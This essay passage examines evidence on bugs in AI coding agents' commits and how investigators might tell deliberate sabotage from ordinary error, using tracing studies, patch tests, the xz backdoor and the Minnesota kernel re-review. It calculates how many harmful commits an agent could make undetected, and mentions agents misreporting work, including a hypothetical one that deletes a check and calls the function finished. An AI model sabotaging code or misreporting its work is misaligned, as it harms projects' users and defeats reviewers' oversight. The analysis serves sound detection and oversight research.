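Most of the evidence against agents comes from measures that don't identify bugs. *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild* (Popescu, Gros and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,560 commits from merged pull requests for each of five agents and the same number for humans. After three days, one week and three weeks, the share of commits whose added lines had all survived was higher for humans than for any agent. Agents' commits also had more churn, meaning that later commits added or rewrote a larger share of the lines in the same files. The differences were statistically significant but small.

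Code that changes soon after a merge may have been faulty, but the change may also complete an unfinished feature or reword documentation. Formatted text files appeared in nearly half of Claude Code's pull requests, a larger share than in human ones. Popescu and colleagues did not separate bug fixes from other edits and leave this to later research.

Size also complicates the survival figures, because a larger commit is more likely to lose at least one line even if its code is just as good. Across the whole dataset, the median pull request changed about 60 lines for humans and 376 for Claude Code. If every line independently had a 99 percent chance of surviving, all the lines would survive 55 percent of the time in a 60-line change and 2 percent of the time in a 376-line change. Real edits affect neighbouring lines together, so the actual gap would be much smaller.

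The projects also differed. About three-quarters of the Codex pull requests were in projects with no GitHub stars, compared with 40.5 percent of the human ones. Such a project may be one person's experiment, which they may rewrite completely within a week. Popescu and colleagues partly allowed for this difference by sampling commits from projects at different levels of popularity, but two projects with equally few stars can still be run very differently.

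A widely reported commercial study also favours humans. *Study finds AI-generated code far buggier than human work* (Knowles, 2025) reports that the code-review company CodeRabbit found about 1.7 times as many issues in 320 pull requests labelled as co-written by AI as in 150 human ones. The issues included readability problems as well as logic and security ones, so the figure doesn't compare bugs alone. CodeRabbit sells AI code review, so it benefits from concern about AI code. ITPro's *AI is creating more software flaws* reports that the company's director of AI acknowledged that authorship was hard to check.

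### The kind of work and the amount of it

A breaking change alters a program in a way that can make other code that uses it fail. Renaming the toy function `name_at` would be one, because every program that calls it by the old name would stop working. Ferdous, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers*, searched for 17 patterns of this kind in Python pull requests. They counted each changed file in each commit separately:

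| Task | Agents: files with a possible breaking change | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| New features | 2.89% | 7.74% |
| Bug fixes | 2.69% | 5.32% |
| Performance | 4.12% | 0.90% |
| Refactoring | 6.72% | 4.36% |
| Routine upkeep | 9.35% | 4.95% |
| All | 3.45% | 7.40% |

Overall, agents made possible breaking changes at half the rate humans did. But the result depends on how much of each kind of work the two groups did. If 80 percent of each group's changes were new features and 20 percent were refactoring, then at the rates in the table, agents would have a possible breaking change in 3.7 percent of files and humans in 7.1 percent. With the proportions reversed, the figures would be 6.0 percent for agents and 5.0 percent for humans, even though neither group had become better or worse at either kind of work.

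The human pull requests were also larger, averaging 36 changed files after filtering, compared with about five for the agents'. A few huge human changes could have supplied many of the human breaking changes. Breaking changes aren't always mistakes, since developers sometimes remove an old function on purpose and tell its users.

The tracing studies have the same problem. Documentation, dependency updates and tests were the most common tasks among the agents' pull requests that Mazloomzadeh and colleagues classified. Some of this work, such as correcting spelling in a manual, can't cause a crash. The samples were matched by project and period, but not by type of task, so the lower rate for agents may mean that people gave them safer work.

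The answer can also depend on whether researchers count bugs per commit or per pull request. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot, 2026) analysed 24,014 merged agent pull requests and 5,081 human ones, and its totals work out to about 18 commits per pull request for agents and under five for humans. If every commit in both groups had a 1 percent chance of introducing a bug, about 17 percent of agent pull requests would contain a bug-introducing commit, compared with about 5 percent of human ones.

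In the sample that Mazloomzadeh and colleagues traced, agent and human pull requests differed negligibly in size overall, so size probably doesn't explain their result. Size does matter for individual agents, because Claude Code's pull requests changed more lines than the matched human ones and Copilot's changed fewer.

### Review, waiting time and tracing errors

The traced samples contain only merged pull requests, which had passed whatever review the project required. In the projects that Mazloomzadeh and colleagues studied, maintainers merged about 85 percent of human pull requests. For agents, the estimated chance of a merge ranged from 84 percent for Claude Code to 43 percent for Devin. If reviewers rejected the worst of Devin's work, the merged pull requests would be better on average than everything Devin submitted. The comparison therefore covers the code that enters projects, which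 is what their users care about, but it is much weaker evidence of how reliable the agents are without review.

Bugs had little time to surface before data collection ended on 20 November 2025, and many probably hadn't. Codex, which wrote three-quarters of the merged agent pull requests in the full dataset, had been available only since May. The human pull requests came from the same periods, so the short wait affects both groups. It hides most of the difference between them but wouldn't reverse it unless one group's bugs took longer to surface. For example, if one group introduced bugs in 15 percent of its pull requests and the other in 10 percent, and a fifth of the bugs had surfaced in both, the observed rates would be 3 and 2 percent.

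Tracing errors shrink the measured difference further. Rosa and colleagues measured a precision of 0.39 and a recall of 0.67 for PyDriller's version of SZZ, as Mazloomzadeh and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose again that 15 percent of the agents' commits and 10 percent of the human ones introduce bugs. Suppose also that SZZ flags 67 percent of the commits that introduce bugs and 12 percent of the others, which gives roughly the measured precision for the human group. SZZ would then flag 20.3 percent of the agents' commits and 17.5 percent of the human ones, so a true difference of five percentage points would appear as less than three.

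This assumes that SZZ makes the same errors in both groups. It may not, because when a fix also touches unrelated code, SZZ is more likely to wrongly blame a commit that added many lines. Such errors could create a false difference between the groups or hide a real one.

These studies don't show that merged commits by agents cause more bugs than human commits. They also don't show that agents are safer, because every result in the agents' favour has at least one plausible explanation other than better code. A better study would compare the same kinds of task, adjust for size, follow each commit for a fixed time and include fixes by agents. Even then, the human group could include commits by unmarked agents, and an average could miss rare problems.

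### Unmarked agents in the human group

Let *a* be the share of agents' commits that lead to bugs, and *h* the share of human commits that do. The researcher measures *a* from the marked commits. But a share *u* of the supposedly human group is really unmarked work by agents. If this work is as buggy as the marked work, the rate in the "human" group is (1 − *u*)*h* + *ua*, and the measured difference is:

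*a* − [(1 − *u*)*h* + *ua*] = (1 − *u*)(*a* − *h*)

The measured difference is therefore the true difference multiplied by 1 − *u*. If agents have a rate of 12 percent and humans 8 percent, the true difference of four points appears as 3.8 points when *u* is 5 percent, 2.8 points when *u* is 30 percent, and two points when *u* is 50 percent. A smaller difference is also harder to distinguish from chance, so a study needs about twice as many commits to detect it when *u* is 30 percent as when *u* is zero.

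The best available figure for *u* is 5.0 percent, which is a minimum. Horikawa and colleagues cite a check of 6,618 pull requests that AIDev had labelled as human, in which 5.0 percent contained an explicit sign of an agent. This more careful search for signs still could not catch agent work that left none.

The method of detection can make *u* much larger. Suppose a project has 1,000 commits, 300 of them by Claude Code. A search for the bot account that finds 3.3 percent of these would identify 10. The other 290 would be counted with the 700 human commits, and *u* would be 29 percent.

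Counting unmarked agent commits as human can't make the worse group look better if marked and unmarked agent commits are equally buggy, but it can if their bug rates differ. Suppose that marked agent commits and human commits both have a bug rate of 10 percent, but unmarked agent commits have a rate of 20 percent because people submit them with less care. If unmarked agent commits make up 20 percent of the commits counted as human (*u* = 20 percent), the "human" rate would be 12 percent, and agents would appear safer than humans. Unmarked commits could also be less buggy than marked ones, if developers tend to remove the mark after rewriting the code themselves. Nobody has measured which is more common.

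### How many harmful commits would change the average

The second limit remains even if every commit has the right author. Suppose that a method such as SZZ flags a share *b* of an agent's ordinary commits, whether for real bugs or by mistake. A share *d* of the agent's commits is harmful, and the method flags each of these with probability *s*. The total flagged rate is then:

(1 − *d*)*b* + *ds* = *b* + *d*(*s* − *b*)

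The harmful commits therefore raise the rate by *d*(*s* − *b*). If *b* is 10 percent and *s* is 40 percent, making 1 percent of the commits harmful raises the flagged rate from 10 to 10.3 percent. If the method flags harmful and ordinary commits equally often, the rate doesn't change, however many commits are harmful.

A rise also has to stand out from chance variation. Among 10,000 commits with a flagged rate of 10 percent, the standard error, which measures this variation, is √(0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 10,000), or 0.3 percentage points. Researchers usually accept a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and want 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting a real rise. To meet those standards, the rise must be about 2.8 standard errors, or 0.84 points, even if the comparison group is so large that its rate is known almost exactly. Dividing 0.84 by the 30-point difference between *s* and *b*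 gives a harmful share of 2.8 percent, so the agent would have to make about 280 harmful commits before researchers would probably detect the rise.

With a comparison group of only 10,000 commits, the number of harmful commits needed rises to about 400. It also rises if harm surfaces slowly. If harmful commits took as long to surface as vulnerabilities do, the best tracer would find about 14 percent of them within a year. The rest would still have the ordinary 10 percent chance of being flagged, so *s* would be about 23 percent and the number needed would be about 670.

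More data helps less than one might expect. For *n* commits, the number of harmful ones needed is about 2.8 × √(*nb*(1 − *b*)) ÷ (*s* − *b*), so it grows with the square root of *n*. With the original values of 10 and 40 percent and a very large comparison group:

| Commits by the agent | Harmful commits needed | Share of the agent's commits |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 90 | 9% |
| 10,000 | about 280 | 2.8% |
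| 100,000 | about 890 | 0.9% |
| 1,000,000 | about 2,800 | 0.3% |

A larger sample can reveal a smaller share of harmful commits, but the number of harmful commits needed for detection still rises. An agent with a million commits could make 1,000 harmful ones and probably not stand out.

Existing comparisons could detect sabotage only if it were common. By the same calculation, with the same assumed values, a study with 2,275 pull requests in each group, like that of Mazloomzadeh and colleagues, could detect it only if about 190 of the agents' pull requests, or one in twelve, were harmful.

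All these figures assume that the agent's ordinary commits are exactly as buggy as those in the comparison group. In practice, they will be somewhat better or worse, and more data won't remove that difference. Suppose the method flags 9 percent of the agent's ordinary commits and 10 percent of the human ones, because the agent makes slightly fewer mistakes. The agent could then make about 320 harmful commits in 10,000 and still be flagged at the same rate as the humans.

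Equal averages therefore don't rule out a good deal of sabotage, and they are almost no evidence against rare sabotage. If one commit in 10,000 were harmful, the flagged rate would rise by 0.003 percentage points, a hundredth of the standard error.

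## Telling sabotage from ordinary error

Hundreds of harmful commits can go unnoticed in an average, so evidence of sabotage has to come mainly from individual changes. Tracing a commit doesn't reveal why somebody made the change. To judge whether ordinary error could explain it (premise 4), an investigator first needs to know what errors agents ordinarily make.

### What agents get wrong by accident

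Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) catalogued such errors in *AI-Generated Code Issues*. They searched public GitHub activity from January 2022 to October 2025 for commit messages that blamed an AI tool for a fault, such as "fixed bug introduced by Copilot". A message had to contain a word for fixing, a word for a problem, a phrase such as "caused by" and the name of a tool, all close together. Two researchers read each of the 914 commits the search returned and found that only 230 were fixes for AI mistakes. Another 485 were false matches, including fixes for problems that an AI reviewer had reported, and the rest were duplicates or no longer accessible.

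Commits show only the faults that got into a project, so Tufano and colleagues also read 299 conversations between developers and ChatGPT. They found 453 exchanges in which the model's code contained a visible mistake. They then interviewed 20 people who use AI coding tools and marked 185 passages about faults. They identified 87 types of issue: 51 from the commits, 25 more from the conversations and 11 more from the interviews.

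About 39 percent of the cases were functional errors, in which the program does the wrong thing. About a quarter were errors such as missing imports and calls to functions that don't exist, many of which stop a program from building or running. About 12 percent made the code harder to read or maintain.

Some of these accidents would look suspicious to an investigator. In one project, Copilot updated the encryption library OpenSSL from version 3.5.1 to 3.5.2 and changed the checksum, which a script uses to verify the downloaded file, to an invalid value. The script would have rejected the correct file, but somebody who saw only that a commit had put a false value into a security check would have good reason for alarm. In another case, a developer asked ChatGPT to extend a program, and the model removed working methods that the developer had requested earlier. One interviewee described an operation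 that destroyed data.

The missing bounds check in `name_at` would also fit the catalogue. Tufano and colleagues found 44 cases in which the code didn't handle an unusual input, and the fix was often a small addition, such as a check for a missing value.

Of the issues, 116 had an identifiable cause on the model's side. The model had lost track of a long conversation in 28 cases, invented a function in 27 and failed to follow its instructions in 24. Another 70 issues came from the user's prompt, usually because the requirements were incomplete. An agent that does something it was told not to do may therefore just be unreliable.

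The catalogue sorts faults by what was wrong with the code, so it can't show whether any were deliberate. Even this sorting was difficult. When both researchers gave a commit at least one label, they initially chose exactly the same labels in 40 percent of cases and agreed on the broad category in 65 percent. People who often disagree about what is wrong with a commit are unlikely to do better at judging why an agent wrote it.

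### Security fixes that leave the cause in place

A saboteur might write a patch that is supposed to fix a vulnerability but leaves it open. AI models also write many such patches when they are asked to help and have no apparent reason to do harm.

In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 for the password-manager company 1Password. They chose six vulnerabilities in widely used software, including Chrome and the Linux kernel. All six became public between March and May 2026, so the models were unlikely to have seen the fixes in training. Each of the maintainers' fixes required changes in several files, functions or code paths.

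Each model made 540 attempts at each vulnerability, 20 for every combination of nine prompts and three ways of working. In one of these ways the model had a single attempt, in another it could check its patch and try again, and in the third it explored freely. The researchers excluded 400 of the 6,480 attempts because the model appeared to have looked for the real fix. The results for the rest were:

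| Result | Share of 6,080 patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the vulnerability without other harm | 26.0% |
| Fixed it, but wrongly changed how the program behaves | 20.1% |
| Left it open, added a new vulnerability, or both | 53.9% |

According to 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), the share of clean fixes was 31 percent when the prompt gave correct guidance and 15 percent when it gave wrong information about the cause or the repair. More than a third of the patches that fixed the vulnerability were fragile, because they blocked the route to the dangerous code but left that code in place. For example, both models in the study often repaired Spring AI, a framework for adding AI features to Java programs, by filtering certain characters out of the user's input. The right repair was to process the input with a restricted component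 instead. Such a filter can pass a test based on the known attack and still let a different attack through.

These figures have serious limits. Wheeler's *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI* summarises a review which found that some prompts specified the wrong fix or forbade testing, and that the models ran only at their default reasoning settings. The review found that 86 percent of 3,067 patches blocked the supplied attack, but warned that this measure is far too generous because a patch can block one attack without fully repairing the vulnerability.

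The grading is also doubtful, because the two models graded their own patches and each other's. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a hostile blog post that quotes the paper at length, reports that the automated grades matched the researchers' review only 65.9 percent of the time. It also points out that no human programmers attempted the same repairs for comparison. The post gives a success rate of 65.0 percent with correct guidance, more than twice 1Password's figure. It isn't clear why the two differ. Hussain's *FLAWED’s Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research* (2026) adds that the paper contains arithmetic errors and overlooks earlier research. The 26 percent is best read as a rough figure for difficult repairs under mixed conditions.

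Other tests support the main finding, though with higher success rates. Wheeler describes PatchBench, a set of 213 repair tasks in C and C++ that checks whether a patch removes the vulnerability itself and keeps the program working. The best agent solved 59 percent of the tasks, and 67 tasks were not solved by any agent. *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a Northwestern University study of 112 real security bugs. The newest Claude model tested stopped the crash about 90 percent of the time, but its patches passed the maintainers' tests for their own fix only about 61 percent of the time.

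*Why LLMs Fail* (2026) gave patches an average score of 0.83 for keeping the program's functions working and 0.25 for removing the vulnerability. So when an agent's security patch keeps the program working but doesn't remove the vulnerability, incompetence is a good explanation.

### How strong each kind of evidence is

A piece of evidence supports sabotage to the extent that it is more common among deliberate faults than among innocent ones. Bayes' theorem makes this exact:

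odds of sabotage after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if sabotage ÷ chance of it if innocent)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Nobody has measured what share of an agent's faulty commits is sabotage, so suppose for illustration that it is 1 in 1,000.

A mismatch between a commit's description and its contents is weak evidence of sabotage. If every saboteur misdescribes the change, and so do half of the innocent agents whose commits are faulty, the likelihood ratio is 2 and a mismatch raises the chance of sabotage from 0.1 to 0.2 percent. Half is a plausible figure for difficult security repairs, because an agent that believes it has fixed a vulnerability will presumably say so in the commit message. Tufano and colleagues also describe a model that kept inventing functions and explaining them confidently, and some of their interviewees complained of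 tools "boldly lying". An unexplained change to unrelated code is more suspicious, but it also happens by accident, as with the methods that ChatGPT removed.

A concentration of faults in security-critical code can be stronger evidence of sabotage, depending on how much of the agent's work is in that code. Suppose 12 of an agent's 30 known faults are in code for logins and encryption. If 10 percent of its work is in that code and its faults are spread evenly over its work, we would expect about three faults there, and the chance of 12 or more would be less than 1 in 50,000. If 40 percent of its work is there, we would expect 12. Agents may also make more mistakes in security code because it is harder to get right, so even 12 faults in the first case could be innocent.

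The ratios for the mismatch and for security-critical code can be multiplied only if the two kinds of evidence are independent, both among deliberate faults and among innocent ones. If 80 percent of sabotage but only 10 percent of innocent faults were in security-critical code, that ratio would be 8. Multiplying it by the mismatch's ratio of 2 would give 16 and raise the chance of sabotage to 1.6 percent. But the two kinds of evidence probably aren't independent, since an agent is most likely to believe wrongly that it has succeeded when the task is a difficult security repair.

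A repeated error can be a sign of a systematic flaw as easily as of sabotage. In the 1Password data, according to flyingpenguin, 129 of 400 ChatGPT patches and 119 of 383 Claude patches for one kernel vulnerability contained the same off-by-one error. The kernel's maintainers had made that mistake in their own fix and corrected it in the next commit. The automated graders caught only 24 of the 248 cases. Since models from two companies and the maintainers all made the same mistake, the most likely explanation is that it is an easy one to make in this code.

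An investigator can also give an agent the same task many times, starting fresh each time, which is impossible with a human contributor. If the agent leaves out the bounds check in 7 of 20 fresh attempts, with different project names and nobody to benefit, a bad habit becomes a much more likely explanation. The test requires the same model and the same instructions, which may no longer be available years later. If the fault never reappears, the investigator learns little, because the original could have been either a rare slip or a deliberate act.

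The fact that a fault benefits somebody is usually weak evidence of sabotage, because almost any vulnerability is useful to intruders. It is very strong evidence when only one party can use the fault. The backdoor in xz, a set of compression tools found on most Linux systems, is a clear example. In March 2024 Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that remote logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to xz, where an account with maintainer's rights had added code that let the holder of a particular secret key run commands on other people's computers. Ordinary errors don't restrict access to the holder of one key, so there was little doubt about intent once people understood the code. Bug tracing played no part in the discovery because there was no fix to trace.

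An agent's recorded session is often the best evidence, because it can include its instructions, the files it opened, the commands it ran and its explanations along the way. The Northwestern researchers learned things from such records that they could not have learned from the code. Pogorelec describes one agent whose edits exactly matched the official fix, and the record showed that it had read a configuration file pointing to the answer. Another agent had fetched the official fix from the web within its first four actions. Records can also show that an agent was not at fault. In some runs the model seemed to be struggling, but a hidden background check in the coding tool had stalled its commands.

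For `name_at`, the session might show that the agent never considered positions past the end of the list. Or it might show that the agent wrote the check, noted that the program would fail without it, then deleted it and reported the function as finished. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all saboteurs left a record like the second, but only 1 in 10,000 innocent agents with a faulty commit did. The likelihood ratio would be 5,000, and the chance of sabotage would rise from 0.1 percent to about 83 percent. Even this record could have an innocent explanation, such as the agent believing that the rest of the program already checks the position.

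Incriminating material in a session record is much stronger evidence of guilt than its absence is of innocence, because the record shows what the agent did and wrote, which may leave out part of what led to the change. The record also often stays with the person who ran the agent, so a maintainer who traces a bug to a two-year-old commit may be unable to get it. If the person who ran the agent ordered the damage, they have strong reason to withhold the record.

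### The University of Minnesota re-review

Linux kernel developers have had to judge a large body of work by contributors whose intentions they had reason to distrust. In August 2020, University of Minnesota researchers sent them changes meant to introduce flaws, as an experiment run without their consent. The Linux Foundation Technical Advisory Board's *Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident* (2021) covers what followed.

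The researchers identified five submissions and described one as an honest attempt at a repair. The kernel's reviewers rejected three of the other four and accepted one. The accepted change was harmless because its author had misunderstood how that part of the kernel works and had written valid code by mistake. Reviewers saw that the code in the three rejected changes was wrong, but one reviewer took the sender for a beginner and offered help. The purpose of the changes became public only when the researchers announced their paper.

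The university's developers then sent nothing for seven months. In April 2021 they submitted more poor-quality patches, and many kernel developers assumed this was another trick. A researcher said it wasn't. A reader commenting on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) accepted that these patches were sent in good faith but called them "indistinguishable from bad faith acting".

Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel maintainer, asked the community to stop accepting changes from the university and proposed reverting 190 old ones, with another 68 to be checked by hand. LWN, a news site that covers Linux, quotes his judgement at the time that the university's submissions had been "almost universally wrong". The completed re-review told a different story:

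| Finding | Commits |
|---|---|
| Correct | 349 |
| Incorrect and in need of repair | 39 |
| Incorrect, but already fixed or reverted | 25 |
| No longer relevant, because the code had gone | 12 |
| Older than the research group | 9 |
| Incorrect, and removed at the author's request | 1 |
| Total | 435 |

The 39 include the accepted change from the experiment, which was valid. Without that commit and the 21 that were irrelevant or too old, 413 commits remain, of which 64, or 15.5 percent, were faulty. The Advisory Board tried to identify the intent behind any flawed patches, and it lists only the one accepted commit as part of the experiment. As far as anyone has established, all 64 were honest mistakes, so an investigator who took a faulty commit as a sign of sabotage would have been wrong every time, even though the commit authors included people who had tried to plant flaws.

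Most of these commits were small bug fixes from research projects that each looked for a particular kind of fault, so other kinds of work could have a rate higher or lower than 15.5 percent. The rate also depends on how carefully the reviewers read each commit. But it suggests that a substantial share of commits is normally faulty, even when the people writing them are trained and trying to help.

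The counts are also relevant to premise 1. Before the re-review, other developers had already fixed or reverted 25 of the 64 faulty commits. Another 38 still needed fixing, although most of the university's commits were one to three years old. Even a perfect tracer starting from the existing fixes would have missed well over half of the faults.

### Does the intent matter?

When the goal is only to repair the code, investigators don't need to determine motive, because a harmful change has to be removed whatever the reason for it. The Linux Foundation Technical Advisory Board said that its audit had to "remove flawed patches regardless of intent".

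The reply fails when reviewers must decide whether to trust the author's other commits. After sabotage, somebody has to reread all of them, including those that look correct, which is far more work than searching for one repeated omission. The re-review of the 435 Minnesota commits took about two weeks, and according to a comment on LWN, the Advisory Board thanked 85 developers for their help. The reviewers also had to find commits that members of the group had made from other email addresses. The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) acknowledged that they missed at least one address, which belonged to a visiting student who had sent four patches. In the xz case, the suspect account had been contributing for more than two years.

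The re-review was worth doing anyway, because it found 38 honest mistakes that still needed repair. But re-reviewing many other contributors' work would probably also find mistakes, and no project has time to reread everything. Suspected sabotage is a reason to review one author's work before another's.

With agents, the source of the intent also determines which commits to reread. If a user told the agent to leave out the bounds check in `name_at`, that user's other commits are suspect, including those written by hand or with a different agent. If the agent followed instructions that an outsider had planted in a file, every session that read the file is suspect. If the model itself was pursuing some harmful aim, every project that has accepted its work is affected. The commit looks the same in all three cases, so without the session record an investigator may have to guess which commits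 to check.

Treating every suspect commit as sabotage until proven otherwise would avoid guessing at intent, but it would also discard correct work. Reverting everything from the University of Minnesota would have removed 349 correct commits, most of them bug fixes, and brought many old bugs back into the Linux kernel. Kroah-Hartman's proposed reverts instead went through normal review, and he dropped a revert whenever developers found that the original commit was valid.

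## What code reviewers miss

The Minnesota re-review found 38 unintentional mistakes that still needed fixing in commits that kernel reviewers had accepted. This shows that reviewers miss some mistakes, but not how often, because nobody counted the ones the reviewers caught.

### Measuring the miss rate

The miss rate is the share of flawed changes that a reviewer fails to notice:

miss rate = flawed changes missed ÷ (flawed changes caught + flawed changes missed)

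It equals 1 minus the reviewer's recall, so one also needs to know how many of the reviewer's objections are false alarms.

In an experiment, researchers plant a flaw in a change, ask people to review it, and count how many report the flaw. This gives an exact miss rate, but only for that flaw and those reviewers. Project records cover real flaws and real reviewers, but they show a missed flaw only after somebody has found it. Suppose reviewers catch 60 of 100 flawed changes, and a year later developers have found 10 of the 40 that the reviewers missed. The records then show 60 catches and 10 misses, an apparent miss rate of 14 percent, when the true rate is 40 percent.

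Counting only the security defects that reviewers catch is even less informative. In *Security Defect Detection via Code Review*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2023) collected 432,585 review comments from four projects, two from OpenStack and two from Qt, a toolkit for building applications. They searched the comments for security keywords, read the 20,995 matches, and found 614 that identified a security defect, or about one comment in 700. Either contributors to these projects seldom introduce security defects or reviewers seldom notice them, and we can't tell which from the comments.

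### Experiments with planted vulnerabilities

Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, planted a flaw much like the missing bounds check in `name_at`. They asked 146 volunteers, most with at least three years of professional experience, to review about 140 lines of Java code for managing employees' holidays. The volunteers did not know the study was about security. Of these, 66, chosen at random, reviewed a version that accepted a number from the user without checking that it was within limits, so a user could benefit by entering a negative one. The other 80 reviewed a version open to SQL injection. It inserted an employee ID directly into a database command, so an intruder could enter part of a command instead of an ID.

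Both flaws come from trusting unchecked input, but 52 of 80 reviewers (65 percent) found the SQL injection and only 14 of 66 (21 percent) found the unchecked number. Lack of effort doesn't explain the difference, because 37 of those 66 found an ordinary bug in the same code. SQL injection is a textbook example that many programmers recognise on sight, but a reviewer has to imagine someone entering a negative number to see the other flaw.

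The researchers then told the participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what it was, and invited those who had missed it to look again. On the second look, 13 of the 28 who had missed the SQL injection found it, but only 7 of the 52 who had missed the unchecked number did. So 45 of the 66, or 68 percent, still missed the unchecked number. Some of them mistook the ordinary bug for the vulnerability.

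This design can't separate the effect of the warning from that of a second look. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, solved this by giving different people different instructions before a single review. Their 150 participants read 160 lines of Java code for registering users on a website, which contained two vulnerabilities:

- If a database command failed, the program wrote the whole command to a log file, including the user's email address and unencrypted password. Anyone who could read the log could read the password.
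- The program stored passwords as hashes, which are scrambled versions that should be impractical to reverse, but it computed them with MD5. This algorithm is old and fast, so somebody who stole the hashes could try a huge number of guesses in a short time.

The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. They gave the first group no special instructions and asked the other three to look for security problems. Two of those three groups each received a different checklist. One had 22 questions, adapted from a checklist by OWASP, an organisation that publishes security guidance. The other kept only the seven questions that applied to this code.

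| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the logged password | Found the weak hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None about security | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The same, with 22 questions | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The same, with 7 questions | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

One sentence of instruction cut the miss rate from 97 to 54 percent for the logged password and from 79 to 39 percent for the weak hash. Across both vulnerabilities, reviewers without security instructions found the vulnerability 12 percent of the time, while those in the other three groups found it 54 percent of the time, about four and a half times as often. Braz and colleagues describe reviewers with instructions as eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, but that figure is a ratio of odds.

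The checklists made no statistically significant difference beyond the effect of the instruction. The paper gives 61 percent for the weak hash in the last row, but 28 of 41 is 68 percent. Even at 68 percent, the gap between that group and the one with no checklist is only three people. Several participants did go back to the logging code because of a question on the checklist. But a question about hashing is little help to someone who believes MD5 is safe, and one participant with a checklist judged MD5 a good choice.

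Reviewers who are given no security instructions are probably the better guide to ordinary practice. In *Software Security during Modern Code Review*, Braz and Bacchelli (2022) asked 182 developers what kinds of issues they looked for in reviews, and only nine mentioned security. When the researchers then asked about security directly, 111 said they always considered it.

The exact rates are less certain. The group without security instructions had only 33 people, so the true share who would notice the logged password could plausibly be as high as 16 percent. The participants reviewed unfamiliar code for a project that didn't exist, whereas real reviewers know their project and have to deal with any problems they miss, which should help them catch more. But the participants who heard about security had good reason to suspect that the code contained a vulnerability, and a standing reminder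 on every pull request might soon lose its effect.

### Caught and missed defects in Chromium OS

The most detailed comparison of real reviews is *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (Paul, Turzo and Bosu, 2021). It drew on records of 404,878 reviews from 2011 to 2019 in Chromium OS, Google's open-source operating system. In this case-control study, the researchers grouped reviews by whether they had caught or missed a security defect, then looked back for differences between the two groups.

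To find vulnerabilities that reviewers caught, the researchers searched review comments for 105 words such as "overflow" and "exploit". They read the matches and kept 516 reviews in which a reviewer had pointed out a real vulnerability and the code's author had acknowledged or fixed it. To find vulnerabilities that reviewers missed, they started with 239 security defects that developers had later fixed. They used a version of the SZZ algorithm to trace each fix back to the commits that had contributed to the defect, then checked the results by hand. This left 374 commits, and they looked up the review that had approved each one.

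The researchers compared the misses and the catches as whole groups, using a statistical model to adjust for differences between them, rather than pairing each miss with a similar catch. The 374 misses make up 42 percent of the 890 cases, but this isn't a miss rate, because the search for misses and the search for catches had different chances of finding them.

Some kinds of defect appeared almost entirely in one group:

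| Type of defect | Reviews that caught it | Reviews that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Call to a function known to be dangerous | 53 | 0 |
| Failure to release memory or another resource | 71 | 4 |
| Poor coordination between parallel tasks | 109 | 13 |
| Access outside a block of memory | 42 | 16 |
| Input not validated | 9 | 72 |
| Faulty access control | 8 | 58 |
| Use of a resource after its release | 3 | 62 |

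Paul and colleagues suggest that reviewers catch defects visible in a few lines and miss those they could find only by running the code or understanding much more of the program. This is plausible, and the result for unvalidated input agrees with the experiment on the unchecked number. But the search words may have exaggerated the contrast. They included "strcpy" (the name of a dangerous function), "leak" and "race", which would find comments about the defects at the top of the table, but no word like "validate", so a reviewer who wrote only "please validate this input" would not have been counted.

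The table also doesn't show clearly whether reviewers would catch the missing bounds check in `name_at`. That flaw could count as access outside a block of memory, which reviewers mostly caught, or as unvalidated input, which they mostly missed.

The statistical model included twelve features of the reviews, nine of which significantly predicted whether a reviewer caught the defect. Given one review that caught a defect and one that missed one, the model ranked them correctly about 91 percent of the time. The strongest predictor was the number of directories (folders) the change touched, with each additional one multiplying the odds of a catch by 0.76. At that rate, a defect with a 50 percent chance of being caught in a change to one directory would have about a 30 percent chance in a change to four. Reviewers were more likely to catch a defect if they had often reviewed the same file or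 the same author before. The odds of a catch were also 4.55 times as high when the change was itself a bug fix.

Reviewers who had done more reviews overall were less likely to catch a defect. Paul and colleagues suggest fatigue or haste as the cause, but a project may also give its most experienced reviewers the hardest changes. The number of reviewers made no significant difference.

Longer reviews caught more defects, but this doesn't show that giving reviewers more time would help. Catching a defect also makes a review longer, because the author has to fix it and the reviewer has to look again.

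### Tracing a fix back to the review

A project could also monitor its reviewers, human or AI, with the method Paul and colleagues used to find missed defects. It would trace each fix to the commit that introduced the bug, find the pull request that brought that commit in, and record who approved it, how long they took and what they discussed. It could then calculate how often changes approved in a certain way, such as by one person or by an AI reviewer alone, later needed repair.

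The resulting count of misses will usually be too low. By the earlier estimate, the best tracer would find only about 38 of 100 harmful commits within a year if they surfaced like ordinary kernel bugs, and about 14 if they surfaced like vulnerabilities. Suppose again that reviewers catch 60 of 100 flawed changes and miss 40:

| | Misses found within a year | Apparent miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws surface like kernel bugs | 15 | 20% |
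| Flaws surface like vulnerabilities | 6 | 9% |
| Every miss found | 40 | 40% |

Tracing errors can also create false misses. If the tracer names the wrong commit, the reviewers who approved it appear to have missed a bug it didn't contain. Paul and colleagues dealt with this by checking every commit by hand, which is practical for a few hundred commits.

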